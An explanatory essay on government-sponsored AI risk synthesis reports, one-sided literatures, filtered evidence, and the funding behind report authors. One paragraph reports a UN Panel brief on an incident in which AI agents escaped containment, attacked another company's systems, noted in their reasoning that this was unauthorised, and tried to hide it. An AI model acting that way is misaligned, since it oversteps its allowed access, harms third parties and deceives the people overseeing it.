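# Government-Sponsored Synthesis Reports and One-Sided Arguments about AI Risk

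## What a government-sponsored synthesis report is

A synthesis report is a document in which appointed experts gather, weigh and summarise existing research for decision-makers, without doing new research. Governments have commissioned such reports on climate change for decades and on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. The best known on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. In 2025 the United Nations founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) to do similar work. Both can be compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

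Much other writing on AI risk comes from charities, companies, and people they pay. A publicly funded report by experts from dozens of countries might weigh the arguments more evenly, but it might also repeat, under a government's name, any slant already in the literature.

### How it differs from other documents

A synthesis report selects and summarizes results from original studies, such as one that gives an AI agent a batch of programming tasks and counts how many it finishes. For example, the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It adds that leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. The report's own contribution was to choose that finding and pair it with that caveat.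 Other writers could have chosen a different finding or left out the caveat.

The writer of an advocacy paper starts from a conclusion and collects support for it. In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a news digest from the London law firm Fladgate, he called on the industry to slow down and cited incidents and dangers to support this. Readers have no reason to expect that he presented the opposing case with equal care.

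The United Nations separates synthesis from policy recommendations, at least formally. Its High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which finished its work in 2024, gave the Secretary-General policy advice. The UN Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

In practice, the line between describing policy options and recommending them is not always clear. Bengio, Clare and their co-writers state that they make no specific policy recommendations, but the International Institute for Sustainable Development summarised their report as recommending several layers of risk management and calling for stronger critical infrastructure. That summary may be imprecise. But an official who has to choose safeguards will probably read a chapter on which safeguards work as advice, and writers can influence the official's decision by what they include.

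### The complaint about the literature

A report's sponsor matters because money may shape which arguments about AI risk get written. The worry is that a small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of the writing that argues for catastrophic risk from AI, while careful rebuttals are scarce because few people have the money or the motive to write them. AI companies have commercial reasons to argue either side, since alarm can bring rules that keep smaller rivals out, and reassurance keeps customers and legislators calm. If this is right, someone could read everything in print and still have filtered evidence, meaning evidence selected according to which side it supports.

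In his essay, Amodei requested a narrow antitrust waiver so that the leading laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". In Fladgate's account, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposing view that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Ferguson suspected the companies' motives but had proved nothing, and Zuckerberg may believe what he said. Either man's argument could be correct whatever his interests are.

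The part about philanthropy and missing rebuttals is harder to establish. Grant records can show who paid for what, but not that the missing rebuttals would have been any good, and rebuttals may be scarce because there are few good counterarguments. The complaint holds only if people work out and publish arguments for one conclusion far more often than *equally good* arguments against it.

Public sponsorship is an incomplete remedy for one-sided arguments about AI risk. It changes who pays and brings in people whom the usual funders did not choose, but the writers of a synthesis report summarise existing research. Where nobody has written the counter-argument, they must either construct it themselves, which stretches their role, or repeat the imbalance in more measured prose. Governments also have leanings of their own. Some fear AI, some fear missing out on it, and many fear both.

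### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, it commissioned a "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI, with an initial mandate of one year. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds that Britain set the procedures unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control. IISD says the UK government commissioned the report, while Wikipedia's article *International AI Safety Report* credits the 30 nations at the summit. Both are partly right, since many governments endorsed the project and Britain organised it.

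The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. It credits 75 experts, including an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN to comment on the work. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and focuses on its risks. It states that it does not aim to assess the benefits comprehensively. Some experts thought progress was by far most likely to slow, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Researchers also disagreed about how likely society was to lose control of general-purpose AI.

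The interim report also has a page of "Differing views", where Ireland's representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". One brief dissent among more than thirty nominees is weak evidence of bias, and a document about risks will sound negative whoever writes it. The objection does show that a nominated expert thought the writers had been too alarmist, and that the procedure let him record his view in the report.

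Bengio and his team published the first full report on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to Wikipedia, 96 experts contributed to it. The team then added shorter "key updates" because it had decided that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, according to the organisers' press release, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first update, of 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk; the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) reproduces it. The second, of 25 November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The department's page for it, *Second key update* (2025), still listed two updates when it was revised on 1 June 2026, and a third does not seem to have appeared since.

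The second full report followed on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, and the writing team alone had over 30 members. After what Bengio's foreword calls extensive consultation, the team narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. Bengio and colleagues say they did this because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and because the UN Panel could take up the broader concerns.

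Those are fair reasons, but the narrowing has a drawback. Some emerging risks, such as AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks, come with documented harms. For others, the evidence is sparse and the theoretical argument is long, and a one-sided literature would distort a summary of these risks most. The participating governments also changed. China is in both the 2024 and 2026 editions, but the United States, which had a Department of Commerce official on the 2024 advisory panel, is not among the countries that the 2026 edition lists as nominating members.

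### The UN Panel

The High-Level Advisory Body proposed a UN scientific body on AI, and member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, founded the body. It provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Each year they are to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, with thematic briefs when they see a need. The resolution lists opportunities first, whereas the International AI Safety Report has never had them as a main subject.

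An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, breaking the earlier consensus. The UN press account of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records that the United States demanded the vote and called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained over the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian state institutions. Britain's representative asked the members to agree and publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

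In March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Bengio now chairs one of the two reports and co-chairs the other, so if the reports agree, they are not two wholly separate opinions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI and its uses in health and farming to human rights, child safety and governance. In it, the members describe their mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". The United Nations press release for the launch (2026) is less even in tone. Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high, and Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act without delay. These statements don't commit the rest of the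 Panel, but many more people will read them than will read the report. Governments discussed the findings on 6 and 7 July in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, this was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due for the second session, in New York in May 2027.

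In the meantime the members have used their power to issue briefs. On 21 September 2026 they published one on an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the Panel concluded that the agents had identified their actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and had carried them out and tried to hide them. The same week, Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quoted one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which goes some way towards a recommendation.

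### The climate model

The UN Panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). The IPCC has 195 member governments. Appointed scientists draw on peer-reviewed literature and work in groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. Government delegates must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Each cycle takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues, who describe this process, say it earns strong political support, which helps the findings pass directly into national and international policy. They also mention the criticism that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. If the criticism is fair, government approval can make a report too reassuring, which is the opposite of what critics of the AI risk literature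 complain about.

Neither AI body has copied this procedure. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues advised the UN to adopt it for a broad, slow report that member states would help write, while independent scientists elsewhere continued a fast annual report on advanced AI. The General Assembly adopted the broad scope but not the joint writing. The United Nations states that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the International AI Safety Report's writers likewise have full discretion over its content. The two bodies resemble the IPCC mainly in their public mandate and international membership.

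### How a report gets made

A government-sponsored synthesis report goes through six steps between the decision to produce it and the published text, and any step can add or remove a slant. The International AI Safety Report provides an example of each step.

1. Somebody pays. The British government commissioned the report, and the secretariat, the staff who organise the work and support the authors, sits in its AI Security Institute and in Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.
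2. Somebody chooses a chair, writers and advisers. For the 2026 edition governments and international organisations nominated the Expert Advisory Panel, but its members only advise. The chair has ultimate responsibility.
3. The team settles the question and decides what counts as evidence. "What are the emerging risks of AI?" and "What are the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI?" lead to different books. The writers of the interim report used published sources only, and since much research on AI skips peer review, not all of those were peer-reviewed.
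4. The writers put disagreement into words. The 2026 summary calls it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. That sentence can satisfy nearly every expert, partly because it gives no odds.
5. Outsiders review the drafts. Subject specialists see early versions; the advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, and people from industry and civil society see a consolidated one. The writers then take up comments "where appropriate", which leaves the last word with them. In the IPCC's summaries governments share it.
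6. The text comes out, and readers can hold its conclusions against those of philanthropic and company reports on the same question. Loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, makes a good test, because hardly any other AI risk depends so heavily on argument.

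## How to tell whether a report has corrected a one-sided literature

Two reports on loss of control may disagree, and comparing them won't show which is closer to the truth unless the reader already knows what a good correction would look like. The obvious standard is balance, meaning that each argument gets weight in proportion to its strength, however many pages people have written for it. This standard is hard to apply because people writing a synthesis report mostly see the arguments that someone has already written down.

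### Filtered evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer better known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, usefully describes the problem in *The Bottom Line* (2007). He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs help show which one it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with true signs that favour B and leaves out every sign that favours A. A buyer can learn from his conclusion only which owner paid more. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes first, then writes down a probability for box B, say 85%. Her number carries information about the diamond because she would have written a different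 one if the signs had been different.

According to *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, people who argue already have a conclusion, and bias does harm when they check their reasoning. They stop checking too early, and when an argument fails they look for a better one only on the side they favour. If that is right, readers should judge a report by how hard its writers looked for faults on their own side, and not mark it down merely because its chair already held strong opinions.

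Even a careful reader faces a further difficulty, because most of her evidence comes from other people's reports. Yudkowsky gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at first. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report.

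The same report of three heads supports different conclusions depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker chose which three tosses to report before throwing the coin, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is 6%. If the speaker wants the coin to seem to favour heads, and would report three heads whenever at least three came up, the probability is 59%, because either kind of coin usually gives at least three heads in ten tosses.

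Filtered evidence still has value, and Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes. A blue stamp on box B is still a reason to think the diamond is there. He adds that people who know a dispute well have probably heard their own side's best arguments, so they cannot assume there are better ones they haven't heard. Someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side should be much more careful. Most officials who read synthesis reports on AI are probably in that position.

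A filtered literature can even be evidence against its own conclusion. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's probability should rise while the clever arguer keeps adding points and drop sharply when he stops, because the listener then knows there are no more to come. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern.net, makes a related point. If a listener assumes that a speaker has picked the best argument available, a weak argument for a view is a reason to believe it less. So if years of paid work on catastrophic risk had produced only weak arguments, a reader would have good reason to doubt the risk.

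### How a literature can lean without money

The economist Philip Trammell described another filter in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, which the forum user Noosphere89 (2025) reposted. People meet an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and hear a first round of arguments. Those who find the arguments weak leave, while the rest raise objections and hear a second round, and so on. After several rounds, nearly everyone still in the conversation is a believer. Trammell thinks most randomly chosen people would be unpersuaded if they had to hear all of the arguments.

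The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of steps. Suppose there are five steps and four in five readers independently accept each one. Only about a third of readers (0.8^5, or 33%) accept all five. Yet because the two-thirds who reject the conclusion are spread across five different objections, believers can truthfully tell any one critic that most people find that critic's objection mistaken.

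A commenter called Raemon objected under the repost that he had spent years reading the sceptics' replies, and that their failure to address the main points was one of the things that convinced him AI risk was serious. Noosphere89 agreed that bad rebuttals are some evidence, but thought the selection effect so strong that a reader can learn little from them. Noosphere89's argument seems stronger, because people who leave early never hear the later arguments and so will write poor rebuttals whether the claim is true or false. Poor rebuttals from critics who had the time and pay to work through the whole case would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

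### Whether opposing interests are enough

Courts deal with selectively presented evidence by hearing from two opposing advocates. In theory, either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but much less well for many-sided questions with non-obvious answers.

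The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied the same idea formally in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They asked when competition between interested parties, each supplying verifiable information, gives a decision-maker everything relevant. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is shrewd and knows both the relevant variables and what each party wants, because such a person can take a party's silence as a sign that it is withholding unfavourable information. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. It can make up for a lack of knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, both competition and sophisticated scepticism are needed.

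AI risk looks like one of those other settings. The parties' interests are not neatly opposed, since AI companies have commercial reasons both to alarm and to reassure, and legislators are rarely well informed about the technology. On this view, a synthesis report gives governments the sceptical reading that they cannot do themselves. But Milgrom and Roberts's parties already hold the information and choose whether to disclose it. If nobody has worked out a rebuttal, scepticism about other people's motives will not produce one.

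### Ten arguments on each side

A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are exactly ten good arguments that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe and ten equally good arguments that it will not. Each is independent of the others and multiplies the odds by 1.5 in its own direction. A reader who starts at 50% and hears all twenty ends at 50%. But authors have written up only eight of the arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and two of the arguments that it will not.

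A careful writer who pools the published literature multiplies the odds by 1.5 eight times and divides them by 1.5 twice. The result is odds of 1.5^6, or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. That is 42 percentage points too high, even though everyone has reasoned correctly from true statements.

A report can correct a one-sided literature in two ways. Its organisers could commission some of the missing rebuttals. If they got five of the missing eight, the count would be eight against seven and the probability 60%. Or the writers could correct for how often each kind of argument gets published. If they knew that authors write up four in five of the arguments for catastrophe and one in five of those against, they could infer that the eight published arguments for and the two against represent ten on each side, and arrive at 50% without reading any of the missing ones.

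That correction gives the exact answer here, but it is very sensitive to the assumed publication rates. Writers who believed that one counter-argument in four reached print would infer eight of them and arrive at 69%, while writers who believed it was one in six would infer twelve and arrive at 31%. Nobody seems to have measured such rates for AI risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them that precisely. Commissioning is cruder, but it produces arguments that other people can read and criticize.

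### False balance

Now suppose that there are ten good arguments for catastrophe and only two against, and that all twelve are in print. The correct odds of catastrophe are 1.5^8, or about 26 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. An editor who insists on equal numbers from each side will include two of each and arrive at 50%. This is false balance, giving two sides equal room when the evidence for them is unequal. Correcting for writing rates also gives too low an estimate here. Writers who apply the four-in-five and one-in-five rates out of habit will get 73%.

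| Good arguments that exist (for, against) | What the writers weigh | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | Everything in print: 8 and 2 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 10, 10 | The same plus five commissioned rebuttals: 8 and 7 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 10, 10 | Estimates from known writing rates: 10 and 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10, 2 | Everything in print: 10 and 2 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 10, 2 | One for one: 2 and 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

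In one of these worlds, a reader sees eight arguments against two, and in the other, ten against two. The two literatures look almost the same, though the right answers are 50% and 96% respectively. Counting publications therefore cannot settle whether a literature is one-sided or correct. Commissioning rebuttals can help test this as well as correct an imbalance. If able people look for the missing rebuttals and find strong ones, the literature was lopsided. If they find little, that is evidence that the literature was right, and the organisers ought to publish that result.

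Giving each side equal space may also mislead readers, even those who don't compare how much space each side gets. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran an informal survey of the American public on arguments for AI risk. A commenter noticed that adding counter-arguments had reversed the direction of the effect, and suspected that the mere presence of a counter-argument had caused this. The commenter suggested following each counter-argument with a response, but admitted that this might just reverse the result again. If the commenter's guess is right, the order of paragraphs can matter as much as their content, and the side presented last gains an advantage unrelated to the strength of its arguments.

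### What the independence assumption hides

The example treats each argument as a separate piece of evidence, but real arguments overlap. If the eight published arguments for catastrophe were really four, each in two versions, the count would be four against two and the probability 69% instead of 92%, even before anyone commissioned new arguments. The sceptical blog post *Against Doom and Pause AI* endorses another critic's essay on why having a lot of arguments is no merit, and tries to collect only rebuttals that overlap little.

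Arguments can also share an assumption. Suppose all eight assume that advanced AI systems will pursue long-term goals of their own. A single successful rebuttal of that assumption would remove all eight and leave only the two counter-arguments, for a probability of 31%. The sceptics' arguments would be equally vulnerable if they all assumed, for example, that progress will soon slow. A panel with a limited budget would do better to find the shared assumptions and commission the strongest possible rebuttal of each than to commission many rebuttals of individual arguments.

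Unlike an independent argument, a rebuttal can at most cancel the argument it answers. If it completely defeats an argument for catastrophe, it returns that argument's factor from 1.5 to 1, but it gives no positive reason to expect safety. Nobody can confidently assign a figure like 1.5 to an argument about AI. The numbers illustrate the direction of an error and roughly how fast it grows, but they would be worthless for scoring real reports.

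### What the UN Panel means by "balanced"

The executive summary of the United Nations Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 defines "balanced" as "a commitment to evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a sensible rule for individual experts, and it rightly allows a pessimistic conclusion when the data support one. But it covers only how experts treat the evidence they see, and filtering happens before the evidence reaches them. Forty people with no undue pessimism who read eight arguments on one side and two on the other would all arrive at 92%.

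The definition also covers only empirical data, whereas much of the case about loss of control consists of argument. The Panel's section on evidence gaps gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, labour markets and the effectiveness of governance instruments. In each, the problem is a shortage of measurements or studies. The Panel does not mention missing counter-arguments, but these are only examples, and it had just three months from its first meeting to finish the text.

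One-sidedness can remain in a report's choice of references. The Panel's members, for example, write that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, and cite only "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky co-founded this non-profit and is one of the paper's four authors. The claim may well be true, but a 2015 paper cannot show the state of control methods in 2026, and a reader who follows the reference finds an early document from one side of the dispute.

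People often confuse balance with other virtues that the United Nations Panel claims:

- Neutrality means recommending nothing. The Panel's mandate requires this, but a writer can refrain from all advice and still hand officials the figure of 92%.
- Representativeness concerns who is in the room. The Panel has gender balance and members from all five of the UN's regional groups, which is good for its legitimacy and for spotting harms that rich countries overlook. Members from 37 countries may still have read the same papers.
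- Consensus means that the members agree. The Panel reports a "broad consensus", and does not expect any member to endorse every point. People who share filtered evidence will agree quite easily, so their agreement does not show that they have heard the missing arguments.

### The case for public reports

Supporters of government-sponsored reports rarely explain why public sponsorship should improve balance. The argument seems to need five premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

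1. The literature on AI risk leans one way. The objection is that sceptical arguments exist and are merely less developed. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, lists several reasons for being more optimistic about AI than his peers, and warns that he will not spend much time justifying them.
2. Who pays explains part of the lean. But Trammell's process would tilt a literature that had no money in it at all, and people who believe that a danger is grave will write about it unpaid.
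3. A public sponsor has no stake in the answer. Governments do have stakes, in attracting investment and in justifying the institutes that they have founded, and public bodies take private money as well. The UN Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.
4. Broad authorship brings in the missing arguments. Breadth of nationality or discipline need not be breadth of opinion. A guest author in Daily Nous' *The Personal Value of Conversations Across Serious Disagreement* observes that people in broad agreement can offer robust criticism but are less likely to raise the hardest objections, because they are less inclined to defend the opposing view.
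5. The procedure lets those authors change the text. Often it only lets them comment. The Irish representative's complaint about the interim report's tone appeared on a page of differing views, and a reader who skipped that page would not know of it.

The sponsor's identity matters less in this argument than it first appears. A charity or even a company could produce a balanced report if its panel included real opponents and their objections could change the conclusions. Without those two conditions, even a disinterested government would fund a report that gave the 92% answer and publish it in good faith. Public sponsorship can plausibly add the power to invite people who would refuse a philanthropist's invitation or never receive one.

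### Questions to put to a report

A reader with the published text and an hour or two can get some way with these:

- How did the writers search for arguments against their main conclusions, and what did they find?
- Where a counter-argument was not in print, did they commission it, and did someone who believes it approve the wording?
- Which of the arguments share an assumption, and who has attacked that assumption?
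- Do the references behind the most alarming and the most reassuring sentences lead to evidence, or to an advocate's earlier paper?
- Do the writers explain why one argument deserves more weight than another, or do they just set them side by side?
- What finding would have changed the conclusion, and has any new finding moved it, in either direction, between editions?
- Did the dissenters change a sentence in the main text, or only add a note to it?

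## Tracing the money behind a report

A government may benefit from one answer over another, though people who favour publicly funded reports tend to assume it doesn't. Readers can check by finding out who commissioned the report, who staffs its secretariat, who employs its authors, and who funded the research they cite. Most of the records are public, and readers can answer the first three questions in an afternoon. A payment does not prove that anyone distorted a conclusion, but it helps readers see who would benefit from a mistake and which passages to check more carefully.

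### Who commissions and pays

The British government commissioned the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The Crown owns the text and lets anyone reuse it under licence. Enquiries go to an address at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for both AI safety and using AI to grow the British economy. The press release for the launch, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), does not give the report's cost.

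Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund help to pay for the United Nations Panel. The last page of its preliminary report acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them, but gives no amounts. Two members of the Panel's secretariat work on fundraising and logistics. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, set up the Omidyar Network Fund, whose technology grants have mostly gone to people worried about corporate power rather than human extinction.

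American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and none of the three donor governments is American or Chinese. Countries that buy most of their AI from abroad have an interest in findings that AI is too concentrated. Three of the Panel's eight headline findings concern the concentration of AI in a few hands or the unequal distribution of its benefits. But these findings are well supported, and most of the UN's 193 member states would want them in the report whoever funded it, so the donors probably made little difference to them.

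As UN experts on mission, the Panel's members have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise bars them from taking direct orders from a donor, but it does not stop a member from quietly avoiding a subject because next year's money might depend on it.

### Who staffs the secretariat

Bengio and colleagues list 14 people in the secretariat, nine from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila. The press release describes the institute's part as "operational support". A report's organisers generally decide when drafts go out and how reviewers' comments reach the writers, so they have some influence even if they write none of the text.

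The institute also has a direct interest in the subject. It tests AI models and funds safety research, so a report that finds such work inadequate helps its case for a larger budget. Its staff support Bengio's report, and he advises one of its research projects. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* says that he will sit on the project's advisory board and that the Canadian government and Amazon Web Services support the project.

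Mila, which the chair founded, is even closer to him. It incubated LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he launched in June 2025 to build safer AI. In announcing a new grant, LawZero (2025) calls Mila its "operating partner" and lists as its press contact one of the five Mila staff in the report's secretariat. This overlap is unsurprising for organisations that share a city and a founder, but it means that part of the secretariat cannot be wholly independent of the chair's other work.

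The UN Panel has tried to separate administration from content. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on substance and language, but to the university on administrative matters. According to a footnote, this protects the Panel's scientific independence. The secretariat's list also includes nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Both run their own AI programmes, and UNESCO wants governments to follow its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

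### Who employs the authors

Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report under Bengio, counting the lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and writing group, but not the advisers. The report lists each writer's employer, so a reader can sort them by employer.

| Employer | Lead writers, chapter leads and core writers | Writing group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 6 | 12 | 18 |
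| Non-profit, think tank or small research organisation | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Government agency | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 24 | 33 |

Just over half of the writers work at universities or research institutes, and they hold six of the nine senior positions. Another 12 work at 11 small organisations, two of them at Forethought, a research non-profit. The one government employee works at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which answers to the same ministry that commissioned the report. Another writer works at the Alan Turing Institute, which also gets most of its funding from British public money.

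The next step is to find out who funds the writers' employers. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk and publishes its grants. It lists four grants from November 2024 to February 2025 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that employs one of the writers. They total $4.4 million, of which $4.0 million was general support, which the recipient can spend as it likes. Open Philanthropy also gave $70,000 to Epoch AI, which employs another of the writers, to improve a mathematics benchmark.

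A university affiliation can also obscure philanthropic funding. Two of the 33 appear only under "University of Oxford", which received $5.4 million from Open Philanthropy for its AI Governance Initiative. A reader would have to check whether either of them works at the initiative. Other large universities take grants from the same funders, so some of the 18 academics in the table may also have connections to philanthropic money.

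Other employers appear in the records of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long worried about human extinction. In 2023 the fund recommended $277,169 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and employs one of the writers. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists GovAI and Forethought. The figures there are amounts that other donors could give, so they don't count towards Tallinn's grants.

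GovAI, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and Forethought employ five of the 33 writers, and the two at Oxford bring the total to seven, or about one in five. A full search would probably find more, since several of the other small organisations also work on AI risk, a field in which a few donors provide much of the money. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025 and that Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, gave $60 million. Coefficient Giving's share is about 70% of the total for the funders listed, although some of them may pass on one another's money.

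An organisation can receive a grant without depending on it. Four million dollars could be most of a small institute's income or a tenth of a large one's, and only the recipient's annual accounts will show which. British charities and American non-profits must file accounts, so readers can work out the fraction for many of these organisations. Readers also can't infer a writer's views from who funds their employer. For example, Sam Manning, the contributor from GovAI, is an expert on AI and jobs, which has little to do with extinction.

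The zero in the table needs similar care. Apollo Research, which employs one of the writers, also holds a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the fund as giving more than $5 million to 11 projects. AI developers run the fund through the Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Funding linked to AI developers may grow, because the bulletin projects that OpenAI's own foundation will give $250 million in 2026, up from nothing in 2025.

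Some connections do not run through an employer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the writers, is at Carnegie Mellon University and counts as an academic in the table. She and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the report's informal reviewers, were also grant evaluators in Tallinn's 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Kasirzadeh worked on a track about fairness. Nothing about this is improper, but only someone who searched for her by name would learn of it.

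The same exercise is harder for the UN Panel, because its preliminary report lists the 40 members' countries but not their employers. At least one member, Joëlle Barral, has worked at Google DeepMind, whereas the table for the other report's writing team shows zero in that category.

### The chair's own laboratory

LawZero's founder leads one report and helps to lead the other. LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could check and restrain AI agents.

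*Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that the laboratory started with nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. These donors, among the best-known funders of work on catastrophic risk from AI, were funding Bengio's laboratory while the 2026 report was still being planned. A grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 brought the total to over $35 million.

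On 19 February 2026, 16 days after the report's publication, Canada's AI minister said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. He was speaking at a side event of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, for which the report had been prepared (Hemmadi 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). On 16 September Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars, with 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and 100 million euros from Germany (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). This is about six times all the funding LawZero had announced a year earlier.

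BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero saying it chose a non-profit structure to be "insulated from market and government pressures". A non-profit has no shareholders, but it still has to keep its funders, and two governments will now supply most of LawZero's money. LawZero (2026), the laboratory's announcement of the September funding, also lists the chip maker Nvidia as a backer.

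Bengio therefore has a stake in how seriously governments take loss of control, because they have less reason to fund his remedy if they think the danger is remote. His defenders can answer that he signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, two years before LawZero existed, so his belief led him to found the laboratory. That is a good answer to the charge that someone bought his opinion, but a weaker one to the worry that having a $300 million project makes it harder for him to change his mind.

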